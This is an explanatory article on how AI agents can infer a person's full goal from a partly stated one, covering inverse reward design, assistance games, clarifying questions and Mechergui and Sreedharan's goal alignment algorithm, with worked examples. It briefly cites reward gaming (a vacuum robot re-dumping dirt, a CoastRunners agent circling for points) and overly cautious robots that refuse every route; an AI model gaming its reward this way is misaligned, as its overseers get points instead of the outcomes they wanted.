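# Acting on human values when the human's goal is only partly stated

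## Why people leave part of a goal unsaid, and what an agent can aim for instead

A person who gives a task to a robot or a software agent usually states only part of what they want. Researchers in two fields study how the agent should act on such a partial instruction. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and human-aware planning is the design of agents that consider people's beliefs when deciding what to do.

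Suppose someone leaving for the weekend tells a household robot to water the plants on the balcony. The robot opens the balcony door, waters every pot and returns to its charger. It has done exactly what it was told, but it has left the door open, and the owner comes home two days later to a cold flat and a wet floor. The *stated goal* is the part of the objective that the user gives the agent, in this case the request to water the plants. The *full goal* is everything the user wants from the task, which here includes a shut door.

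### Four reasons for an omission

The owner may have forgotten to mention something, such as the lemon tree that is spending the winter in the bedroom. Other things seem too obvious to say, such as that the robot should not drench the neighbour who sits on the balcony below. The owner may also think a result will happen anyway. If they believe the balcony door swings shut by itself, they won't think to ask the robot to shut it. Finally, the owner may think a result is impossible. They would like the fern moved out of the sun, but they don't ask because they wrongly believe the pot is too heavy for the robot to lift.

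The boundaries between these reasons are a little soft. A user who leaves something out because it seems obvious knows that things could go wrong and trusts the robot's common sense to prevent that, whereas a user who thinks a result is bound to happen is relying on the door to shut. Bad results that the user thinks are impossible also belong under "bound to happen", because believing that the door cannot stay open is the same as believing that it will shut.

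These differences matter once the robot tries to find out more. If it asks "Is there anything else?", the owner may well remember the lemon tree but will not mention the door. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that such open questions fail when the omission comes from the user's beliefs about the task. For example, nobody asks for tea made with water, because nobody imagines making it any other way. They would have the agent use a *query*, which names one particular thing and asks whether the user cares about it. "Would you mind if the door stayed open?" is easy to answer, but a robot could ask about hundreds of such things, and most owners would stop answering after a few.

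Better instructions would help too. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found under-specified goals to be a recurring difficulty. People have trouble stating their preferences explicitly, and they cannot imagine enough scenarios to cover every eventuality. Yet the review found no research that explicitly set out to improve how people express their values, goals and preferences.

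### Plans, rewards and policies

Researchers describe such cases precisely by writing the task as a planning problem. A *fluent* is a statement about the world that is true or false in each state. The balcony needs only three: *door shut*, *can full* and *plants watered*. A state is the set of fluents true at a given moment, so three fluents allow 2³ = 8 states. In the standard form, used in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a planning model consists of the fluents, the actions, the starting state, the goal and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which make some fluents true and others false. The *goal* lists the fluents that must be true at the end; the rest may be true or false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where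 the goal holds, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

At the start, only *door shut* is true. Filling the can makes *can full* true, and opening the door makes *door shut* false. Watering requires a full can and an open door, and it makes *plants watered* true and *can full* false. If the stated goal is *plants watered* and the optimal plan is the one with the fewest actions, that plan has three actions and ends with the door open. An optimal planner doesn't add a fourth action to shut the door, because the goal doesn't include *door shut*.

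This kind of planning assumes that every action has one certain result. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) allows for chance. It describes a task by its states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The solution is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Many formulations discount later rewards, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward next week.

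Suppose the robot can water the plants with a hose in 5 minutes or with a can in 20. The designer gives it 10 points for watered plants and subtracts 0.1 for every minute. The hose then earns 9.5 points and the can 8, so the best policy under this reward function uses the hose. But suppose the hose also has a one-in-four chance of flooding the balcony below, and the owner would count a flood as a loss of 20 points. The hose is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points to the owner on average, while the can is still worth 8. The hose would be the better choice only if the chance of a flood were below 7.5 percent. The designer's reward function doesn't include floods, so the robot has no reason to consider that chance.

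Mistakes of this kind can look sensible on paper. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

### Two models and a goal

The agent's model, the user's model of the agent and the full goal are easy to confuse. The *agent's model* is the description of actions, effects and starting situation that the agent uses to plan. In the robot's model, an open door stays open until somebody shuts it. The *user's model of the agent* is what the user believes about the agent's abilities, its situation and how it will act. The owner believes that the door swings shut once the robot is back inside and that the robot cannot lift the fern. The full goal lists what the owner wants,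 not how doors work or what robots can carry.

In the owner's model, every plan that waters the plants also ends with the door shut, so "water the plants" covers the door too. The instruction is incomplete only in the robot's model, where a plan can water the plants and leave the door open. A *misspecified objective* is one that the agent can fully satisfy while failing the full goal, and whether an objective is misspecified depends on the model in which the agent carries it out. Two owners who want the same things may therefore give different instructions, because only one of them knows that the door could be left open.

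Users can also go wrong without holding a wrong belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may know what the agent can do and still fail to work out which plan it will choose. For example, an owner may know that the door stays put but not see that the shortest plan leaves it open. The agent's own model can also be wrong, and in real robots it often is. Most of the formal work treats that model as true, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

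### Two aims

*Outcome alignment* means bringing about what the full goal requires, even by means the user did not expect. Mechergui and Sreedharan adopt this aim and accept that the resulting behaviour "may look nothing like what the user expected". A robot with this aim could carry the pots to the shower, rinse them there and carry them back. If the owner would object to soil in the shower, keeping the shower clean is part of the full goal too. Planners can express a preference about the means as an extra fluent that must hold at the end, such as *shower clean* or *no pot moved*, so an agent with this aim can still take into account how it achieves the goal.

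*Explicable behaviour* is behaviour close to what the user's model of the agent predicts. Sreedharan and colleagues judge a plan by its distance from the plans the observer expects, but they leave open how to measure that distance. Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily bad; they mention a toddler who plays an excellent chess move. Expected behaviour can also be unwelcome. An owner who has watched the robot dribble water across the parquet for a year expects it to do so again, so keeping the floor dry would be less explicable than dribbling.

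An agent can therefore meet either aim without meeting the other. In the table's example, the owner expects the robot to fill the can, go out, water the pots and come back in, with the door closing behind it.

| | Close to what the owner expects | Far from what the owner expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full goal met** | The robot waters the pots with the can and pushes the door shut on its way in. | The robot carries the pots to the shower, rinses them, puts them back and shuts the door. |
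| **Full goal missed** | The robot waters the pots with the can and leaves the door open. | The robot sprays the pots with a hose from the window and floods the balcony below. |

The lower left cell is a problem for anyone who hopes predictable behaviour will be enough. The robot performs exactly the actions the owner had in mind, so an owner who was watching would notice nothing odd until the door failed to move. One of those actions has a different effect in the owner's model than in the robot's.

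There is still a good case for a robot being explicable, meaning that it acts as its owner expects. An owner who can predict the robot can stay out of its way and has less need to ask what it is doing, since people want explanations mainly when behaviour differs from what they expected. But the robot may have to pass over a plan that is more efficient or otherwise better in its own model. Sometimes it cannot do what the owner expects because, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, it may be unable to execute a plan that works in the owner's model.

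Outcome alignment avoids that drawback but requires information that is harder to get, because the agent has to know the full goal and the user stated only part of it. A robot that guesses the goal wrongly and treats any means as acceptable can do damage its owner had no chance to foresee. Knowing the user's model helps with both aims. An explicable agent conforms to that model, while an agent that aims at the outcome uses it to interpret the instruction, by inferring what a person with those beliefs must have wanted in order to say what they said.

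### Where the two aims come from

The early warning that later researchers quote most comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns to stop it. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In the sentence just before that warning, he wrote that unsatisfactory results are only to be expected when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and communicate it incompletely.

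The name "value alignment" came later, and it is uncertain who coined it. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) used it for a situation in which a user and a technological artifact lack a common frame for the problem, and the artifact can perceive and do only a limited range of things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spread the phrase. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traced it to an essay Russell wrote in November 2014, and Russell used it again in 2015 when he answered the website Edge's annual question. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, asked Russell in person, and he replied that he had not coined the name.

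Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues define the problem formally as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. In one of their examples, the human can make two items of office supplies, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, and a robot that reads this as near indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The most efficient way to do a task can therefore be a poor way to show what one wants.

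The signal works only if the person knows what the robot can make. The game has one set of robot actions and one account of their effects, and it does not separately model what the human believes about them. Mechergui and Sreedharan object to this gap in earlier work on value alignment, which allows for people who express their wishes badly but does not model how they might be mistaken about the agent.

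Philosophers have asked what an agent should align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. An agent that follows instructions can go wrong like the one in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. An agent that follows intentions has to grasp implied meaning, and Gabriel suggests that this may require understanding the culture and institutions behind people's words. Because intentions can be misinformed or harmful, Gabriel also considers preferences, interests and moral values. But "what I intend it to do" could cover only the result or also the way of reaching it, and outcome alignment and explicable behaviour differ on this point.

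The word "alignment" has since come to cover much more than following instructions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish task reliability (a system does what people want of it) from avoiding social harm and from preventing a takeover by advanced AI. Research on partly stated goals belongs mostly under task reliability.

Human-aware planning developed separately. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, early AI researchers were reluctant to put people in the loop, partly because they feared a kind of cheating in which the humans would do most of the intelligent work. Interest rose later, and the International Joint Conference on AI made human-aware AI its special theme in 2016. The AAAI conference has had a special track on it since 2018. Researchers in this field mostly study cases where the agent's behaviour surprises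 an observer. The agent can then change its behaviour to fit the observer's expectations or explain itself by correcting the observer's model, which the field calls *model reconciliation*. Either way, the agent usually knows its goal from the start. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent instead uses the differences between its own model and the user's to work out what the user was hoping for, and then looks for its own way to bring that about.

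## A robot meets terrain its designer never mentioned: the stated reward as evidence

The designer who wanted the plants watered quickly never thought about floods, so the robot's reward function gave it no reason to avoid the hose. But a robot could treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wants, keeping in mind that the designer wrote it for certain situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

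"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes to lava. Alice's reward function is the stated goal, and it contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

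A reward function with a lava penalty produces the same driving on dirt and grass as one without. Alice had only dirt and grass in mind, so either version would have satisfied her. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

### From the stated reward to the true one

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training world, where "good" means good by her true reward. Let *s* be the reward function she states and *w* a candidate for the true one. Let V(s, w) be the average true reward, according to *w*, of the behaviour that *s* produces in training. The likelihood of the stated reward is then

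P(s | w) = exp(β · V(s, w)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good the designer is at her job. At β = 0 she picks a reward function at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · V) over every reward function she could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule inverts the likelihood to give the posterior, the robot's belief about the true reward after it has seen the stated one:

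P(w | s) ∝ P(s | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief beforehand.

Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and every cell on the way subtracts 1. The robot believes the true reward either treats lava as harmless or subtracts another 5 points for each lava cell, with prior probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Alice could have written a reward function with or without the lava penalty, and she wrote the one without it. Let β be 1, and let the robot always take the best route for the reward function it has.

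If the training yard has no lava, the best route crosses six cells whichever version Alice writes, and it is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points under both candidates. The probability that she leaves the penalty out is therefore e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁴) = 0.5 under both candidates, so the posterior stays at 80 to 20.

Now suppose the training yard did have lava, with a shortcut of four cells, one of them lava, and a detour of six. Without the penalty, the robot takes the shortcut, which is worth 6 points if lava is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. With the penalty, it takes the detour, which is worth 4 either way. If lava is harmless, Alice leaves the penalty out with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88. If lava is harmful, she leaves it out with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁴) = 0.05. The robot's belief that lava is harmful therefore falls from 20 percent to about 1.3 percent. Alice wrote the same reward function for the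 yard without lava, but there the missing penalty was little evidence of whether lava is harmful.

### Planning for the worst case

Suppose Alice trained the robot in the yard without lava, and it now has to choose between that same shortcut and detour.

| Route | Lava harmless (80%) | Lava harmful (20%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, four cells, one of them lava | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
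| Detour, six cells | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates still drives across the lava. Planning for the average is the same as planning with a single reward function, the mean of the candidates, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. If candidates in which lava is harmful have a total probability of 20 percent, a sample of ten will include at least one about nine times in ten, and the robot takes the detour. At 1.3 percent, a sample of ten includes one only about one time in eight.

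Worst-case planning requires the candidates to share a zero point. Suppose we subtract 20 points from every route under the "harmless" candidate. It still prefers the shortcut by 2 points, but its values are now −14 and −16, lower than any under the "harmful" candidate. The worst case for both routes then comes from the "harmless" candidate, so the cautious robot chooses the shortcut through the lava. The researchers tried three zero points, and the best one set the average behaviour from training to zero.

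Z(w) is also hard to compute, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. One approximation uses a finite sample of those functions. In another, the robot pretends it has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour Alice's reward function produces in training, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is.

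### Tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in simulated grid worlds they called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had never seen it in training. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. In the test, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that took its reward function literally could drive to the lava as if it were the target. The robot using inverse reward design could not tell from training which sensor's readings Alice meant to reward, so it went to the target that registered as the target on both.

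A harder version had no signal for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The stated reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers fitted it to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The robot using inverse reward design again entered lava less often than the literal robot. Every method did much worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for the target before it began planning.

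No human designer took part in the tests. The researchers drew the stated rewards at random in the simple versions and fixed them in advance in the harder ones. The tests therefore show that the method can handle a terrain the designer forgot, but not that people make the kind of mistakes it assumes. Its model of the designer treats errors as independent, but a designer with a wrong belief about the robot makes systematic errors, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work.

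A designer can also give the robot more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each training environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the robot treats these functions as independent evidence about one true reward. If even one of those environments had contained lava, the missing penalty would have been some evidence that the designer didn't mind the robot crossing it.

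### The game behind the method

Writing a reward function is one of many actions that reveal what a person wants. In the game of staples and paperclips, everything the human does can be evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called such games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call them *assistance games*. Formally, an assistance game is an MDP with two players, whose actions together determine the next state. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees, though both players know the prior probability of each value. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions.

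Because the robot's payoff in the game is the human's reward, the robot tries to get coffee for its owner. If it instead watched its owner every morning and adopted the owner's reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. The researchers also worked out when the human should make one staple and one paperclip to teach the robot how much they value each. Someone working alone would make one of each only if they valued the two equally. With the robot watching, they should do so whenever paperclips account for between 41/92 and 51/92 of the combined value, or roughly 45 to 55 percent.

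Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state, in this case θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally if it tracks only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history. But planning over all the beliefs it might come to hold still takes an enormous amount of computation. For years researchers solved only small games, typically with about ten possible goals on a small grid.

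### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the building game Minecraft. A player sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. With 11 by 10 by 10 cells and ten block types, counting air, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

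An assistant trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of its early attempts put blocks in the wrong place. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the player will do next, and a tree search uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the player's own block placements and removals from 245 to 179.

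Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, on average giving AssistanceZero 3.1, a human expert 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate that expert's kind of help 1.7. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others of the same kind.

The result depended on a realistic simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and made the simulated player by combining imitation of them with planning. The worst assistants were those trained with players that just pursued the reward as well as they could. The experiment leaves out much of what makes partly stated goals difficult. The player knows exactly what the finished house should look like and can watch every block go up, so a mistaken belief about the assistant has little chance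 to do harm.

However, being able to watch and correct a robot doesn't always help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that treats human actions only as work on the task. In the paper's block-building game, two shapes are still possible. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The robot gives A a probability of 20 percent, but the human wants A and puts a block at the side. A person who wanted B would do that half the time, so the probability of A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot therefore puts a block on top and completes B. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot adds the side block, which also completes B. Whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below one third, the human cannot stop it from building the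 wrong shape.

A robot that expects the human to be communicating would infer that someone who wanted B would have shown it by building upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute this interpretation exactly, but only for games in which a single human action can settle the goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the human's wishes may change from round to round. With ten possible wishes and ten actions for each player, there are already 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms run in reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is false. The guarantee requires the human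 to follow an algorithm too, which limits how far it applies to ordinary users.

### When a question is worth asking

The robot facing lava could also ask Alice whether lava is harmful. It would then take the shortcut if she said no and the detour if she said yes, for an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 points. Choosing a route by its average reward, without asking, earns 5. The answer is worth 0.6 points, so the robot should ask if the burden on Alice is smaller than that.

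*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants based on language models. The assistant writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each goal would answer a question, and asks the question only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking.

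The researchers tested it on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. But language models simulated the users, and the assistant looks only one question ahead. The calculation also can't help with a wish unless the assistant thinks of that wish or of a question that touches on it.

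### What an unbroken vase shows

People leave evidence of their preferences even when they aren't trying to communicate. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room where people live is already arranged largely as they want it. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is still intact after she has lived around it for some time, which suggests she took care not to break it.

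Suppose a careless person has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase each day. The vase would then survive 30 days with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, whereas with a careful person it would almost certainly survive. A robot that began with even odds should now be about 96 percent sure that Alice is careful.

The algorithm makes this kind of inference for many features of the room at once. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. It then looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely and adds a weighted version of it to the stated reward.

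In one test, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery. The train was still running, and only one of its two spare batteries remained. The stated reward mentioned only the purple door, but the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it fetched the last battery. Two other methods, which penalise changes to the room, treated using the battery as damage and let the train stop.

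A robot using the same method broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Alice would have left that vase intact even if she were careless, so the robot could not learn her preferences from its condition, just as it could not learn about lava from training on dirt and grass. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and it avoided breaking it.

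Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knows how the world works and that a programmer has listed the relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues used neural networks to learn the features and to simulate backwards. They recovered a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the state of a room with the same mathematics as other human choices that reveal a reward. If nobody has trodden on a carpet beside a paved path, the robot can infer that it should keep off the carpet too.

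### One reward for two pictures of the task

All these methods assume that the person's true reward is the same in the task they pictured and in the real one. In inverse reward design, Alice's true reward is the same in the training yard and beside the lava. In an assistance game, both players know the rules, and only the reward is hidden from the robot. The vase method applies what Alice wanted in the past to the robot's errand.

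With that assumption, inverse reward design can deal with some mistaken beliefs. The owner of the balcony thinks the door always swings shut. If the robot knows this, it can treat the world as the owner imagines it as the training world. The door never stays open there, so the missing penalty for an open door is no more informative than the missing penalty for lava, and a cautious robot shuts the door. But the owner also thinks the fern is too heavy to move. No plan the owner imagines involves moving it, so the robot can't tell whether the owner would welcome that, and a cautious robot leaves the fern in the sun. The method can therefore protect things the owner wrongly thought were safe, but achieving something the owner thought was impossible takes more than this method by itself. Mechergui and Sreedharan have since proved that in some cases no single true reward exists. Their experiments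 used a modified version of inverse reward design as the baseline.

Caution has drawbacks even when the assumption holds. In the lava example, the detour lowers the reward by an average of one point per trip, and four times out of five it is unnecessary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. If its starting position is the zero point, a robot that is very uncertain about the reward stays where it is. That may be sensible beside lava, but a household robot that stops at every new object would not be much help. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using the posterior well.

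Caution also protects only against possibilities the robot considers. If both candidates in the example had treated lava as harmless, the worst-case planner would have taken the shortcut. A poor description of the world can cause the same failure and make it harder to notice. If Lavaland had recorded only the amounts of red, green and blue in each terrain's colour, probably no simple weighted sum of those amounts would have come close to Alice's true reward. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include her true reward, but it also gives a worst-case planner more reasons to refuse every route.

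## A robot asked for tea: recovering the full goal from a plan it cannot carry out

A user can narrow what the robot has to consider by explaining how they would do the task. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user wants good leaves but doesn't say so. They do suggest a plan, which is to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. They don't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

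The robot cannot carry out the plan, but it can still learn a lot from it about what the user wants. Few people would bother with a ladder if any leaves would do. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the problem of using such clues *goal alignment*.

### Where the full goal must lie

Let G be the stated goal, here just *tea made*, and let G* be the full goal, which also includes *good leaves used*. Let R(π) be the set of fluents that are true after the robot performs the actions π, according to the robot's own model. The stated goal is *misaligned* with the full goal if at least one sequence of actions π exists for which

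G ⊆ R(π) but G* ⊄ R(π)

The stated goal is a misspecified objective in the robot's model because it allows at least one bad plan. "Make tea" is misaligned even if the robot happens to use the good leaves, because it could have used the poor ones.

Now let U(π) be the set of fluents that are true after π according to the user's model of the robot, and let πᵤ be the user's plan. In the robot's model this plan breaks off at the ladder and has no end state. In the user's model it ends with tea made from good leaves and a ladder standing by the cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that people can recognise a result that satisfies them even when they can't list everything they want from it. If the user thinks the plan would satisfy them, everything in the full goal must be true at the end of it, as they imagine it:

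G ⊆ G* ⊆ U(πᵤ)

A *goal alignment problem* consists of the robot's model, the user's model, the stated goal, the user's plan, and a user who can say whether any fluent belongs to the full goal. The robot has to find a plan π that achieves every fluent in the full goal (G* ⊆ R(π)), if there is one, while asking as few questions as possible. If the user also describes how they would do the task themselves, the robot simulates that plan using the user's beliefs about their own abilities.

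The upper limit U(πᵤ) lets the robot act without working out exactly what the full goal is. Four unstated fluents allow 2⁴ = 16 possible full goals, and the largest of Mechergui and Sreedharan's test problems has 69 unstated fluents, which allow about 6 × 10²⁰ goals. A robot that can make every fluent in U(πᵤ) true can satisfy all of these goals at once, so it doesn't need to ask the human anything.

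The owner of the balcony might tell the robot to fill the can, open the door, water the pots and come back in. In the owner's model the door then swings shut, so U(πᵤ) contains *door shut*, and the robot shuts the door without asking. But the owner thinks the fern is too heavy for the robot, so it is still in the sun at the end of any plan they can imagine. A wish to have it moved lies outside U(πᵤ), and the definition excludes such wishes. Goal alignment can recover what a user takes for granted, or expects because they wrongly believe the robot has some ability, but not what they have given up on as impossible.

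The model can also cover unwanted side effects if it includes a fluent for their absence. A user who imagines no spills expects *floor dry* to be true at the end, so the robot has to keep the floor dry or ask about it.

### From the user's plan to the robot's

The algorithm alternates between planning and asking.

1. The robot checks that it can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, it reports that no plan exists.
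2. It simulates the user's plan in the user's model and looks for a plan of its own that makes everything in that end state true. If it finds one, it uses it and asks nothing.
3. Otherwise, it puts the unstated fluents in a queue, with the most valuable question first.
4. It asks about the first fluent in the queue. If the user cares about it, the robot adds it to the goal and checks that the goal is still achievable. If the user doesn't care, the robot drops the fluent and checks whether it can now achieve the goal together with everything left in the queue.
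5. It repeats step 4 until it has an answer or the queue is empty.

The robot can stop asking questions early in three cases. In the first, the user insists on a fluent that the robot can't achieve. In the second, the user insists on several fluents that the robot can't achieve together with the stated goal. In both cases no plan can satisfy the user, and the robot reports that. In the third, the robot finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, every fluent the user has confirmed and every fluent it hasn't asked about. That plan will satisfy the user however they would have answered the remaining questions.

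Suppose the robot can't climb but has a long arm that reaches the top shelf. The end state of the user's plan contains *tea made*, *good leaves used*, *water used*, *ladder by the cupboard* and *ladder used*. The robot can achieve all of these except the last, so it asks whether the user would mind if it didn't use the ladder. The user doesn't mind. The robot can achieve all the remaining items, so it stops asking and makes the tea with good leaves.

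The robot also carries the ladder to the cupboard and leaves it there. The user doesn't care where the ladder is, but the robot hasn't asked, so its plan has to cover the ladder's position along with every other fluent it hasn't asked about. The algorithm reduces the number of questions the robot asks, but sometimes makes it do unnecessary work.

### Which question comes first

To order the queue, the robot estimates how likely each fluent is to belong to the full goal. A user whose plan is longer than the stated goal requires probably had a reason for the extra effort. For each fluent f, the robot therefore finds the cheapest plan in the user's model that achieves the stated goal and f together. If C(πᵤ) is the cost of the user's plan and C(f) the cost of that cheapest plan, then

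p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(πᵤ) − C(f)|)

The closer the two costs are, the better f explains the user's effort. As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliably the user chooses well, which here means choosing low-cost plans.

Suppose every action has a cost of 1 and β is 1. The user's plan has a total cost of 5. The user also knows about the poor leaves, so in their model the lowest-cost way to make tea takes two actions, getting the poor leaves and making the tea.

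| Unstated fluent | Cheapest plan that includes it | Difference from the user's plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *good leaves used* | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| *ladder used* | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| *ladder by the cupboard* | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| *water used* | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The good leaves and the ladder explain the extra effort equally well. Water gets the lowest weight, although hardly anyone would accept tea without it. Every way of making tea in the user's model uses water, so wanting water can't explain why the user fetched a ladder. The formula therefore gives too little weight to wishes that people leave out because they seem obvious. The robot still respects them, because it drops a fluent only after the user has said it doesn't matter.

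The formula also works only when the user's plan includes a detour. If the user had forgotten about the poor leaves, the lowest plan cost for tea in their model would already be 5, so all four differences would be zero and the weights would be equal.

Mechergui and Sreedharan adapted the formula from work on plan recognition, which infers a person's goal from their actions. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) makes a finer comparison. For each possible goal, it compares the optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the optimal plan that doesn't. In the tea example, this would help distinguish a user who wants the good leaves from one who wants the ladder used. The user's plan is the only way to get the good leaves, but somebody who just wanted to use the ladder could make tea with the poor leaves and then climb the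 ladder, also in five actions. The probability of seeing the user's plan is therefore 1 if they want good leaves and 0.5 if they want the ladder used.

The robot then works out what each answer would be worth:

value of asking about f = p(f ∈ G*) · V(yes) + p(f ∉ G*) · V(no)

V is how sure the robot would then be that it can, or can't, achieve the full goal, with 1 meaning certain. Computing V exactly would require checking every possible full goal, so the robot approximates it. V(yes) is 1 if the robot can't achieve f. In all other cases, V is the product of the probabilities of the fluents that the robot can't achieve, leaving out f when the answer is no.

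The weights give only the ratios between the probabilities, so suppose that a weight of 1 means a probability of 0.5. The question about the ladder is worth 1, because either answer settles whether the robot can succeed. The other three questions are each worth 0.5. The good leaves get no priority despite their high weight, because the robot can use them whether or not the user insists on them, so the answer wouldn't change what it does.

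By this calculation, the robot needs to ask only one question. But in ten runs of the tea example, Mechergui and Sreedharan's program asked 4.2 questions on average and as many as eight. The program may have used the weights as probabilities without scaling them down. The ladder would then have a probability of 1, all the questions would be worth the same, and their order would be arbitrary. With eight fluents in random order, the robot would need 4.5 questions on average to get to the one about the ladder.

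### Why a particular question works better than "is that all?"

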